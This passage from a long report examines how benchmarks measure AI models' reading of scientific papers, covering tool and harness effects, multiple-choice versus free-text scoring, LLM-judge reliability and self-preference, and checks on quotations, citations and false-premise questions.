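In the rerun, GPT-5.2 scored 0.564 on the figure images without tools, so its leading score of 0.663 on the leaderboard almost certainly came from a run with tools and high reasoning effort. The tools in these tests are mainly web search and code execution. A model with web search might find the paper an image came from, so even the image mode may not test figure reading alone when tools are on.

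Tools can also change how models rank. Without tools, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.345 across LABBench2 and came fourth of the five models that Edison Scientific ranks. With tools and high reasoning effort, it averaged 0.609 and came first.

*BioMedArena* (2026), a toolkit for building biomedical research programs, gives another measure of the harness's effect. The same two Gemini and four Claude models answered seven of LABBench2's question sets, averaging about 50% in a baseline setup and about 71% with the toolkit.

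The gains were uneven. On papers, patents and trial records, the models already scored 75–93%, and the toolkit added at most 9.4 points. It added 38.1 points on supplements, 41.9 on databases and 52.0 on tables, raising scores from 10–25% to 50–65%. Scores on figure questions reached only about 26%, because the toolkit's tools return text. Even that is higher than expected if every question required seeing the figure, so some models may have found the underlying data in another file or guessed well.

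### Later models

The models on Edison Scientific's leaderboard are no longer the strongest. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on LABBench2 in an open-web setting, and the table compares its scores with the best on the leaderboard. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted organizations, while Fable 5, the general release, is the same model with more safeguards.

| Evidence, found by open search | Best leaderboard score | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
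|---|---|---|
| Figures | 42.6% | 48.3% |
| Tables | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Main text | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| Supplements | 36.8% | 65.9% |

Scores for finding and reading main text had barely changed, and figures remained the hardest category for every model Anthropic tested. The large gain on supplements is harder to attribute to the model, because Anthropic used its own harness, and *BioMedArena* reports a 38-point gain on those questions from a new harness alone. The tasks are also on a public website, so an open-web test has to keep models from reaching the answers, as Anthropic does for Humanity's Last Exam with a list of blocked addresses.

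Scores are much higher when the model starts with the image. The same card covers CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from arXiv papers in eight fields, and the original FigQA from LAB-Bench. A second card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, omits both, as well as LABBench2. It instead includes Chartography, a new test from the data company Surge AI with 100 tasks on specialized charts, such as the survival curves in clinical trials. "With tools" here means the model could crop the image and run Python code on it, but could not search the web.

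| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench FigQA | Claude Mythos Preview | 82.4% | 89.3% |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Claude Mythos Preview | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

Cropping lets a model use all its image tokens on one part of a chart, and code lets it measure positions instead of estimating them. These tools help a little on FigQA, where the model chooses among options and a rough reading is often enough. They help much more on Chartography, where the answer must fall within a range that experts set for each chart. Without tools, Fable 5.1 gets more than half of the Chartography questions wrong. Anyone who quotes a chart-reading score should therefore say whether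 the model could crop the image.

Fable 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on FigQA in Anthropic's tests because Fable's biology safeguards flagged the images. When these safeguards intervene in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead. A biologist using Fable, the general release, may therefore get worse answers about a figure than they would expect from the published Mythos score.

### Matching the claim to the input

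Each form of input supports a different claim about a model.

| What the model receives | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | The model can answer from the words and cleanly extracted tables of a paper | Whether it can read charts, or cope with a badly extracted PDF |
| Page images | It can read pages as printed, charts included | Whether it would cope with longer papers or smaller print |
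| One figure or table | It can read a graphic that someone has already picked out | Whether it would find the graphic or connect it with the methods |
| Whole PDF | It can find and use evidence in a known paper | Whether it would find the paper |
| Retrieved passages | The search and the model work together on questions of this kind | How either would do with a different partner |
| Question and open search | The whole system can find and read the evidence | Whether it would do as well without web access or on an unpublished manuscript |

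We can conclude much less from a low score, because any step may have failed. To find out which one did, evaluators can give the same model the same questions in two modes, as LABBench2 does, and compare the answers one by one. If a model answers a figure question from the image but not from the PDF, it probably failed to find the figure. If it also fails with the image, a better search won't help.

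Giving the model the whole PDF is closest to what most readers do when they upload an article and ask about it, but this mode has the fewest newer results. Neither of the two Anthropic cards gives a PDF score on LABBench2, so the best scores are still GPT-5.2's 64% on figures and Claude Opus 4.6's 88% on tables. The nearest later evidence is from GDP.pdf, another Surge AI test, which has 100 tasks on professional documents such as dosage tables and quarterly filings. In Anthropic's harness, Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the test's grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them.

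A test that supplies papers as PDFs may not deliver every page to the model. Anthropic's interface rejects requests above 32 megabytes, so its testers truncated the largest GDP.pdf files, while Surge AI dropped them. Research papers with many high-resolution figures can also be large. A test harness should record how many pages of each paper reached the model, so that testers can set aside questions whose evidence was on the missing pages.

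## Scoring the answers

Software can score multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but scoring free-text answers requires deciding whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. For this, researchers first used formulas that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and many now use LLM judges. All of these methods, including multiple choice, sometimes give marks for things other than understanding, and which model scores best can depend on the method used.

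### Multiple choice

FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench* (2024) uses multiple choice because its developers did not think models could reliably grade answers for most kinds of task. The format avoids that problem but gives models part of the answer. A model that misreads the results table of the invented pain trial and arrives at 57% will still choose 60% if that is the closest option. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found the same problem in real calculations. Models that had calculated a badly wrong value often repeated it in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, they wrote that their value was not on the list.

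Models can also use the options to guess the answer without the source. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, and they kept about half of their accuracy when the videos were withheld. Question writers can check for this flaw by showing a model the options without the supporting text. In such a check on questions from *SciCustom* (2026), a method for generating science tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22%, close to random guessing. This is good evidence that the wrong options are plausible, but it doesn't show that the answers marked correct are right.

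### The same questions in both formats

The effect of the format is easiest to see when the same models answer the same questions with and without options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) did this with six chatbots and 150 questions about the news. Over 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. If the chatbots had guessed at random whenever they couldn't produce the answer, they would have scored about 77% with options. The other ten points must have other causes, such as ruling out options, recognizing an answer they couldn't produce, or strict grading of the free text. The multiple-choice scores exaggerated how often each chatbot was right, but the chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

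*LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers to the same questions about long recordings, using five models. The free-text answer earned partial marks in about 39% of all cases. Models succeeded in both formats in 21% of cases, failed in both in 15%, succeeded only with options in 19% and succeeded only without them in 6%. Excluding partial marks, nearly half of the multiple-choice successes became failures when the model had to answer in its own words. The 6% is evidence that options can also mislead. On one summary question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options.

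Nobody appears to have published a fully matched comparison of multiple-choice and free-text answers to questions about research papers. Laurent and colleagues report accuracy 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2, which uses free-text answers, than on the multiple-choice LAB-Bench. But they also wrote mostly new questions and often made models find the source themselves, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of format alone. Some of their LitQA3 questions are older LitQA2 questions, reworded to work without options. Scoring those questions separately in both forms would give a direct estimate.

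### Word overlap

ROUGE-L, the older of two common formulas, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. It then combines the sequence's length as a fraction of the answer with its length as a fraction of the reference. For the invented trial, suppose the reference is "The treatment relieved 60% of the completers."

| Answer | ROUGE-L (out of 100) | Correct? |
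|---|---|---|
| The treatment relieved 40% of the completers. | 86 | No |
| Three in five patients who finished the trial had relief. | 12 | Yes |

BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in context as a list of numbers, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. It can therefore match "finished" with "completers" and score the second answer more fairly. But it would still score the first answer highly, because six of the seven words are identical and the two percentages have similar representations.

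Formulas such as ROUGE-L can rank models badly. On RPC-Bench, the peer-review benchmark from Chen and colleagues, the highest ROUGE-L score went to Monkey, a small model for reading images.

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Correctness (LLM judges) | Completeness (LLM judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 20.16 | 55.19 | 17.08 | 11.27 |
| GPT-5 | 16.89 | 54.52 | 69.10 | 67.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.75 | 50.62 | 64.31 | 64.97 |

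Length is part of the reason, because a long answer dilutes whatever it shares with the reference. Monkey's answers averaged 425 characters, GPT-5's 1,717 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3,925. Monkey's printed answers support the judges' scores, though those could be wrong too. One question was about how a paper normalizes its scores when measuring classification accuracy. The paper normalizes probabilities over the answer options, but Monkey gave only the ordinary definition of accuracy, correct answers divided by the total.

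### How RPC-Bench makes and marks its questions

Chen and colleagues presented RPC-Bench at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. To build it, they had GPT-4o split each review and the authors' reply into single comments with matching responses. GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 each rewrote these as questions and answers. GLM-4-Plus then discarded items that nobody could answer from the paper, such as those about corrected typos and promises of future work.

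Four people with at least a master's degree took over for the validation and test sets, two as annotators and two as reviewers. They practised on ten papers until at least 95% of their work passed. The annotators saw the two rewrites without the models' names and could choose one or write their own. They rewrote 66% of the answers by hand but only 19% of the questions. Each item took five or six minutes. That is enough time to compare an answer key with the authors' reply and find the passage in the paper, but not to read the whole paper. A key can therefore match the reply and still miss something relevant elsewhere in the paper.

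The 28 "models" tested on the benchmark's 2,787 questions include several that are counted twice, once with extracted text and once with page images. Scores were usually lower with page images. Software marks the true-or-false claims. LLM judges mark the rest without seeing the full paper, using only its title and abstract, the question, the reference answer and the model's response.

A judge who has only the answer key can't check claims the key doesn't mention. One question asks how WizardLM, a language model, handles instructions outside its "evolved set", the training instructions that a language model has rewritten to be more demanding. The key describes a technique for inventing instructions on new topics. Given page images, GPT-5 answered that the developers kept the original instructions in the training data and returned failed rewrites to the pool for another try. That is a reasonable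 reading of the question. Given the extracted text, GPT-5 gave the same account and then added the technique in the key. A judge comparing the image-based answer with only the key would probably mark it wrong.

The definition of correctness adds to the problem. Chen and colleagues compare correctness to precision, the share of the response that is accurate. But their instructions ask the judge how much of the reference answer the response accurately reflects, which is close to completeness. Most of the large models score nearly the same on both measures, including GPT-5, with 69.10 and 67.33. An invented detail that doesn't contradict the reference answer may barely lower a response's score.

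### Why GPT-5's score drops from 68 to 37

The headline figures for GPT-5 come from three averages: 69.10 for correctness, 67.33 for completeness and 54.93 for conciseness. Chen and colleagues combine the first two with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number, and then multiply by conciseness:

2 × 69.10 × 67.33 / (69.10 + 67.33) = 68.20

68.20 × 0.5493 = 37.46

GPT-5's whole drop from 68.20 to 37.46 therefore comes from the conciseness mark, not from worse understanding of the papers. With the same conciseness mark, even a response that matched every key perfectly would score only 54.93. GPT-5's answers were about twice as long as the reference answers, which averaged 830 characters. The instructions asked for concise answers but allowed up to 3,000 characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers averaged more than that limit, and its score fell from 64.64 to 20.05.

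Chen and colleagues attribute the long answers to models' limited ability to understand the papers, but their own fine-tuning experiment suggests otherwise. After further training on the benchmark's training questions, two small models wrote shorter answers but matched the answer keys no better.

| Model | Correctness and completeness | Conciseness | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.72 | 41.56 | 13.60 |
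| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 32.41 | 77.07 | 24.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.27 | 48.20 | 17.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 35.17 | 78.58 | 27.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.48 | 41.37 | 24.19 |

After fine-tuning, both small models beat Claude Sonnet 4 on the final score, although they score more than 20 points lower on correctness and completeness.

There is a case for grading length, because padding wastes a scientist's time, and some of the weaker systems repeated one sentence until the response ran to thousands of characters. Chen and colleagues also argue that separate scores would make a verbose answer look better than it is. But an answer can be longer than the key because it includes a useful caveat, and multiplying the two scores hides whether a model misread the paper or wrote too much about it. The 68.20 score is more informative about whether models understand papers, and conciseness should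 be reported separately beside it.

### Ranking models and grading single answers

To check the judges against people, Chen and colleagues sampled 300 free-text questions. For each question, they took the three responses closest in length and asked annotators which response in each pair was more correct and complete. They then measured agreement in two ways.

One measure compares the judges' and annotators' ratings of whole models. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating, turns wins and losses into one strength score per model. The strengths from the judges' choices had a correlation of about 0.92 with those from the annotators' choices, where 1 is a perfect match. The other measure is agreement on single pairs of answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges scored about 0.73, or 0.70 to 0.71 when they gave whole-number marks instead of decimals.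 A judge and the annotators disagreed on roughly one pair in four.

A judge can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second because random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose a judge's marks are typically off by 20 points out of 100, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 2,000 answers, the average would typically be off by less than half a point, so a model that deserves 68 would almost always rank above one that deserves 60. But the judge would correctly order two single answers that deserve 68 and 60 only about 61% of the time.

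The wide range of model scores also makes a high correlation easier to reach. Scores for correctness and completeness ran from 8.50 to 68.20, and a judge doesn't need to be precise to tell those extremes apart. A correlation of 0.92 over that range is weak evidence that the judges can separate GPT-5.2 at 65.40 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 64.64. Averages are even less useful when a judge gives every model nearly the same score, as happened in Imran and Solanky's study.

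A second benchmark, *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), shows the same pattern in other fields. Its questions come from survey articles, and each has a list of points that a good answer should cover. People with doctoral-level training and GPT-4.1 mini both rated how fully answers covered each point, from 0 to 4. Their average ratings differed by only 0.11, but GPT-4.1 mini judged a point completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts. The correlation between their ratings was 0.63.

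Agreement can be even lower when the task is more open-ended. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared research outputs on each of 100 samples. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the expert majority only 50% of the time, and a majority vote of three LLM judges agreed with it 69% of the time. The judges did better on objective criteria, such as whether an output met the stated requirements (78% to 84%), than on clarity (50% to 66%).

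Some checks depend on single answers, such as finding which questions a model gets right only when given the paper, or only when shown the figure. If a judge misgrades many individual answers, some of the apparent gains and losses will be grading errors, so people should grade by hand at least the answers that change between runs.

### Longer answers

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, and answer length can cause such errors. Yifei and colleagues normally ask for answers of about 250 words. When they dropped that limit for a sample of questions, the average answer from Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research grew from 267 words to 1,431, and its coverage score rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. The increase may be real, since a longer answer can cover more points, but it doesn't mean the system found out more about any one of them. It is therefore hard to compare two systems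 tested at different lengths.

A judge may also prefer longer answers simply because they are longer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long medical answers kept high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. RPC-Bench's check of its judges can't rule this out, because it compared only answers of similar length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored six points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 for correctness and completeness while writing almost twice as much, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better reading.

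### Judges that favour their own family

A judge that ranks its own answer first isn't necessarily biased, because the answer may be the best one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this objection to simple comparisons of the scores that judges give themselves and others. Ansari and colleagues control for the answer's quality by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer second out of eight, and the other seven judges rank that answer fourth on average, the bias is two places.

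One study tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 620 questions from practising US physicians. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The judges did not know which model had written which answer. Telling them reduced the bias by 0.09 places. The bias also persisted when the judges had no grading criteria. One possible cause is a preference for a familiar style. Another is that a model makes the same error when answering and judging. If it wrongly states in its answer that a drug is safe, it will also accept that claim as a judge.

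These judges had no reference answer. Having one should reduce bias but may not remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges with a rubric still favoured models from their own family. The bias also varies by model. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the bias was about as large as the gap between the two models' scores.

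RPC-Bench is exposed to this problem because GPT-5 helped to grade its own answers. Chen and colleagues compared three candidate judges and kept the two that agreed best with people, which by their published figures were GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Bias is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5's lead of nearly 10 points over Claude Sonnet 4, but it could explain part of its 3.6-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published results average the two judges' marks, which dilutes the bias but also prevents readers from measuring it. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a third judge would have reduced accuracy little, if at all, since it agreed with people almost as well as the other two. When Inspect Evals reran LABBench2, it used a judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade GPT-5.2.

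The choice of judge can change scores by more than such gaps between models. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, changing the judge moved the scores of the same answers to video questions by up to 14.7 points. A score from an LLM judge therefore means little without the judge's name and version.

### Writing a rubric for the judge

A rubric sets out what the judge should give marks for. RPC-Bench's rubric is anchored, meaning that it describes each level of the scale, but it uses the same descriptions for every question. For example, an answer earns between 3 and 4 for correctness if it represents most of the reference accurately with only rare errors. The judge has to decide which parts of the reference matter most.

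Question-specific rubrics help somewhat. On Yifei and colleagues' benchmark, a judge that simply chose the better of two answers agreed with experts 71% of the time. Agreement rose to 74% when the researchers combined its choice with ratings of the points in the rubric. Two experts agreed with each other 84% of the time.

More elaborate grading doesn't always help, though. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a model to grade essays, biology answers and safety tests. Giving the model one complete rubric worked best, cutting the average distance from the experts' marks by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Breaking the rubric into separately judged criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. The two results are compatible if the gain on *ResearchQA*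 came from telling the model what experts in the field consider important, since breaking up an existing rubric adds no such information.

For a question about a paper, a single rubric can describe the acceptable answers at each level. The implication question about the invented pain trial, which asks whether the claim that the treatment relieves more patients is correct, could use this one:

| Marks | What the response contains |
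|---|---|
| 3 | Concludes that the trial does not settle the claim and supports this with figures, such as the 30 and 10 patients who left early, or with a calculation showing that the gap could be due to chance |
| 2 | Reaches the same conclusion for a sound reason but gives no figures |
| 1 | Doubts the claim without a reason that the paper supports |
| 0 | Repeats the abstract's claim, or declares the treatment worse |

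This rubric accepts either of the trial's two weaknesses and gives no marks for length. Someone who understands the trial has to write the rubric, which is more work than copying the authors' reply from a review. To check the judge, two experts should mark a sample of responses with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's marks. The tester can then report how often the judge's marks match the experts' on individual answers, and how often the experts' marks match each other.

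## Checking quotations and false premises

Unlike an evaluator, a scientist asking about a new paper has no answer key and has to check the model's answer against the paper. This is quick if the model quotes the right sentence and slow if it gives only a number. A test should therefore also measure whether the model points to evidence that a reader can find, and whether that evidence supports the answer.

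A test also needs some questions that can't be answered from the paper. Readers don't know in advance what a paper contains, so they ask about things it never reports or build a mistaken assumption into the question. If every question has an answer, the test doesn't penalize a model for always giving one.

### How ResearchQA checks an answer

Imran and Solanky's *ResearchQA* benchmark, on which an LLM judge gave models nearly perfect grades, tests both abilities. It has 6,211 questions on 494 open-access papers in machine learning, public health, education, environmental science, history and the humanities, mathematics, psychology and social science. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and listed the passages that support each answer. The eight models answered their 100 questions through Open Paper, a tool for asking questions about papers, which requires a model to attach a quotation from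 the paper to each claim.

Software calculates three of the main scores, including citation accuracy, the share of a model's quotations that appear in the paper's text. Extracted text often has broken words, stray spaces and altered punctuation, so the software removes these differences from both the quotation and the paper before comparing them. Imran and Solanky decided against matching by similarity of meaning because an invented sentence on the right topic could pass.

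Section coverage, the measure that replaced citation recall, gives partial credit when a model quotes suitable passages from only some of the required sections. Suppose a question about the invented pain trial requires the group sizes from the methods section, the relief rates from the results and the number of dropouts from the supplement. A model that quotes only the methods and results covers two of the three sections and scores 0.667. The score weights all sections equally, even though the missing dropout data could reverse the conclusion.

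The refusal score applies only to questions that have a false premise or ask about something the paper doesn't cover, such as the placebo group in a study that had none. A response scores 1 if the model declines to answer or all its quotations are genuine, and 0 if any quotation is not in the paper.

| Model | Citation accuracy | Section coverage | Refusal score | Factual accuracy (LLM judge, out of 5) |
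|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.817 | 0.955 | 0.870 | 5.000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.834 | 0.902 | 0.783 | 4.970 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.840 | 0.776 | 0.783 | 4.906 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.786 | 0.755 | 0.870 | 4.910 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.809 | 0.876 | 0.739 | 4.980 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.843 | 0.739 | 4.802 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.652 | 4.990 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.700 | 0.636 | 0.478 | 4.745 |

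The judge's marks for factual accuracy differ by only 0.255 on a five-point scale, while the refusal scores range from 0.478 to 0.870. Citation accuracy ranges from 0.700 to 0.845, so even for the best model, the software couldn't find about one in six quotations.

On every measure, the models' scores varied most on integration questions. Section coverage on these ranged from 0.542 to 0.958 and citation accuracy from 0.444 to 0.821. Some of that spread must be chance, because the sample has only about two dozen integration questions. On questions that draw on a single section, no model scored below 0.703 for citation accuracy or 4.829 for factual accuracy.

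Imran and Solanky also had the judge rate whether answers were grounded in the paper. Every system scored 5.000, because the judge didn't have the paper and could only assess whether an answer sounded grounded. The software is stricter because it searches the paper's text.

### One model as author and grader

The software's scores are not fully independent of Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the passages that count towards section coverage, and a Gemini judge rated factual accuracy. The two Gemini models scored highest on both measures. They may be the best readers, but another Gemini model would also be more likely to pick the same passages and phrase an answer in the same way. Imran and Solanky acknowledge possible bias in the judge's marks and the style of the questions. They spot-checked some questions, but no outside expert has checked a sample.

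Imran and Solanky work at Khoj, whose team makes Open Paper, the reading tool that ran the test. The tool's search step and instructions affect every score. In early trials, the strongest models' answers barely differed in quality whether they used the tool or received the PDF directly. Imran and Solanky left this comparison out of the main results, partly because models without the tool don't produce quotations in a form the software can check. The published scores therefore describe models working inside Open Paper and don't show whether the tool helps.

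### Genuine quotations that fail the check

Imran and Solanky treat a quotation that the software can't find as fabricated, but some probably fail because of text extraction errors. Their harness sends the PDF itself to models that can read one, while the software searches text extracted from the file. A model can copy a sentence exactly as printed and still fail if the extraction garbled it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, ran a similar check in which models copied from text that software could search directly. They gave 14 models 222 questions about four American clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. GPT-5.4's quotations were genuine 97.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% in Open Paper. Extraction errors may account for much of that difference, although the instructions and documents also differed.

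By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest citation accuracy in Open Paper, 84.5%, but only 69.0% of its quotations from the guidelines were genuine, the second-lowest figure of the 14. A citation accuracy score therefore applies to a particular model, set of instructions and source text, and may not carry over to another reading tool.

### Genuine quotations that don't support the claim

A word-for-word quotation can still leave part of a claim unsupported. Suppose a model says a treatment relieves 60% of patients and quotes a results table in which 42 of the 70 patients who completed the trial had relief. String matching can confirm that the quotation is genuine, but it can't detect that the table excludes patients who dropped out.

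Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reader could verify a claim from its quotations alone by giving an LLM judge only the claim and its quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the best result, 78.3%, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.6%. Two people who independently labelled 70 cases agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, though both had helped write the study.

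In nearly all of Claude Opus 5's failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, the model wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but didn't mention 12 weeks. A doctor checking this claim would have to open the guideline to confirm the timing. Less often, models made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the source, or applied it to more patients.

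Most of the missing evidence was in text that the models had already read. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge search those sections for further quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so the model had mostly quoted too little. Its long sentences were part of the reason, because they contain more details to support, but it also trailed GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Explicitly telling the models to support every point helped most of them somewhat.

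The documents were guidelines, which state recommendations directly, and the questions came from their text. Research papers may be harder because the support for a claim is often spread over a method, a table and a caveat. The results still show how much a high citation accuracy score can leave out.

Citing a whole paper is even less reliable. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models had attached to answers about biomedical research. Every citation was to a real paper, but only 37.4% of the papers fully supported the claim, while 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second judge classed 10.6% as the wrong paper, so the figure depends on the grader.

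A citation doesn't prove that the model used the source either. *Cited but Unused* (2026) looked at answers in which small open models gave a value from memory instead of the one in the supplied passages. The four larger models in the test added citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. Research described in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) helps to explain this. It found that whether a model adds a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

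### Finding the page that holds the evidence

*LitTraceQA* gives the system only a question and a list of 27,487 papers on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The system must return the location of the evidence. For a table or figure, this means the paper, the type of evidence, the page and the table or figure number. For a passage of text, it means the page.

One question asks for the average improvement on real tasks from each of two methods for teaching robots to handle objects, and the number of tasks in each case. The answers are 28% over 12 tasks and 42.5% over four. Three language models that tried the question without the papers all gave plausible but wrong numbers, such as 25% over four tasks and 18% over six. A reader could easily check these answers against the right pages but would otherwise find them hard to doubt. The question is labelled as based on a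 figure, but it can be answered without one because the text of the two papers states all four numbers.

The public set has 55 questions, and a larger collection has 4,978. A language model wrote the larger collection from the text of papers, and software checked that the evidence appeared in those papers. The benchmark's paper doesn't document human review of the larger collection.

In a 2026 competition, teams ran their systems on 71 test questions. *Lit3R* (Ise, Kumagai and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came fourth, which answered every multiple-choice question correctly and scored 0.992 for finding papers, but only 0.737 for locating evidence. *TRACE* (Gupta and Godara, 2026) reports the same pattern for another team's system, which scored 0.980 on multiple choice, 0.973 for papers and 0.685 for evidence. The evidence scores are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the share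 of cited locations that are right and the share of the right locations that the system cites.

Some of the lost marks come from strict matching, which gives zero for citing the page next to the expected one. A system can also lose marks for reading a different version of the right paper, because page numbers can vary between versions. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) found that the expected pages for tables and figures matched 72% of the time in publishers' copies but only about 41% in preprints.

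Chauhan's own system, built on Claude Sonnet 5, often cited a page even when the model had not been given a right one. The system selected four pages of each paper for the model to read. In 52 of 97 cases these included at least one right page, and 45 of the model's 48 citations were to the right page. In the other 45 cases the model could have returned nothing, but it did so only 14 times. It cited a wrong page 24 times and a right one seven times, helped by a list of the paper's tables and figures. Chauhan solved the selection problem by sending whole papers, which fitted easily within the model's limit.

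He also checked whether the pages that the final system cited supported its answers. They supported 39 of 67 parts of answers, but this support hardly predicted which parts were correct. Among the multiple-choice answers, 15 of the 16 unsupported ones were right, as were 22 of the 25 supported ones. The model may have known those 15 answers, deduced them from the options or read them on pages that it didn't cite. A reader still couldn't confirm them from the cited pages.

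The competition scores a blank the same as a wrong answer, so withholding unsupported answers could not raise the score. Withholding the 16 would have cut the system's multiple-choice accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7%.

### What the refusal score measures

ResearchQA's refusal score is meant to reward models that don't invent an answer. But it checks only whether the quotations are genuine, not whether the model notices the false premise. In the invented trial, nobody received a double dose. If a question asks what share of patients on the double dose had relief, the score treats four possible responses like this:

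| Response | Quotation | Refusal score | Does the response correct the premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody received a double dose | Genuine, from the methods section | 1 | Yes |
| 60% had relief | Genuine, from the results | 1 | No |
| Nobody received a double dose | Reworded, so the software can't find it | 0 | Yes |
| 60% had relief | Invented | 0 | No |

The second response would mislead a reader and still get full marks. The third is correct, but scores zero because of a faulty quotation.

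The published figures suggest that responses like the third were common. All eight refusal scores are consistent with a set of 23 questions, of which gpt-oss-120b failed 12. The judge's reference answers for these questions identify the false premise, so a response that accepted it should get no more than 2 out of 5. But the judge gave every model an average of at least 4.478 on these questions, so no model lost more than 12 of the 115 points, and none can have had more than four responses marked 2 or less. The judge must therefore have given at least eight of gpt-oss-120b's 12 failures a mark of 3 or more. If the judge is right, in most of these failures the model handled the premise well but quoted the paper badly.

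An earlier version of the score had the opposite fault. It accepted quotations only from a prepared list of passages that refuted the premise, so a correct refusal failed if it quoted any other genuine passage. When Imran and Solanky changed the rule, scores rose by about 65 percentage points for the same models. The eight models now average 0.74, so under the old rule they might have averaged about 0.09 and appeared almost unable to handle a false premise.

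It would be better to give each response two marks. A judge or a person would mark how it handled the premise, and software would check whether its quotations are genuine. The premise mark would separate the first two responses in the table, and the software's mark would show that the third response's only problem is its quotation.

### When the paper gives no answer

A false premise contradicts the paper, so a model can often quote a sentence that corrects it, but there is nothing to quote when the paper doesn't mention something. If a model says that the invented trial's paper doesn't report side effects, a reader or a tester writing the answer key can confirm this only by searching the whole paper, including the supplement. For most questions of this kind in ResearchQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed no supporting passage, so a person would have to search the paper to confirm that the answer is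 missing.

Questions from real readers avoid part of this problem. *PeerQA* uses reviewers' questions, and the papers' own authors marked 112 of the 579 as unanswerable from the final text. Baumgärtner and colleagues prompted five older models, the latest being GPT-4o, to answer if the text contained enough evidence and otherwise to say there was no answer. Mistral 7B and Command-R tended to answer too often, while the Llama and GPT models tended to decline too often. A single accuracy score could hide both faults. For example, a model that answered every question would be right about answerability most of the time, because most of the questions have answers.

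A test of only unanswerable or false-premise questions has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by objecting to everything. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared methods for making models catch false assumptions in general and medical questions. Methods that caught more false assumptions also rejected more true ones. On assumptions taken from questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Searching the web didn't solve the problem.

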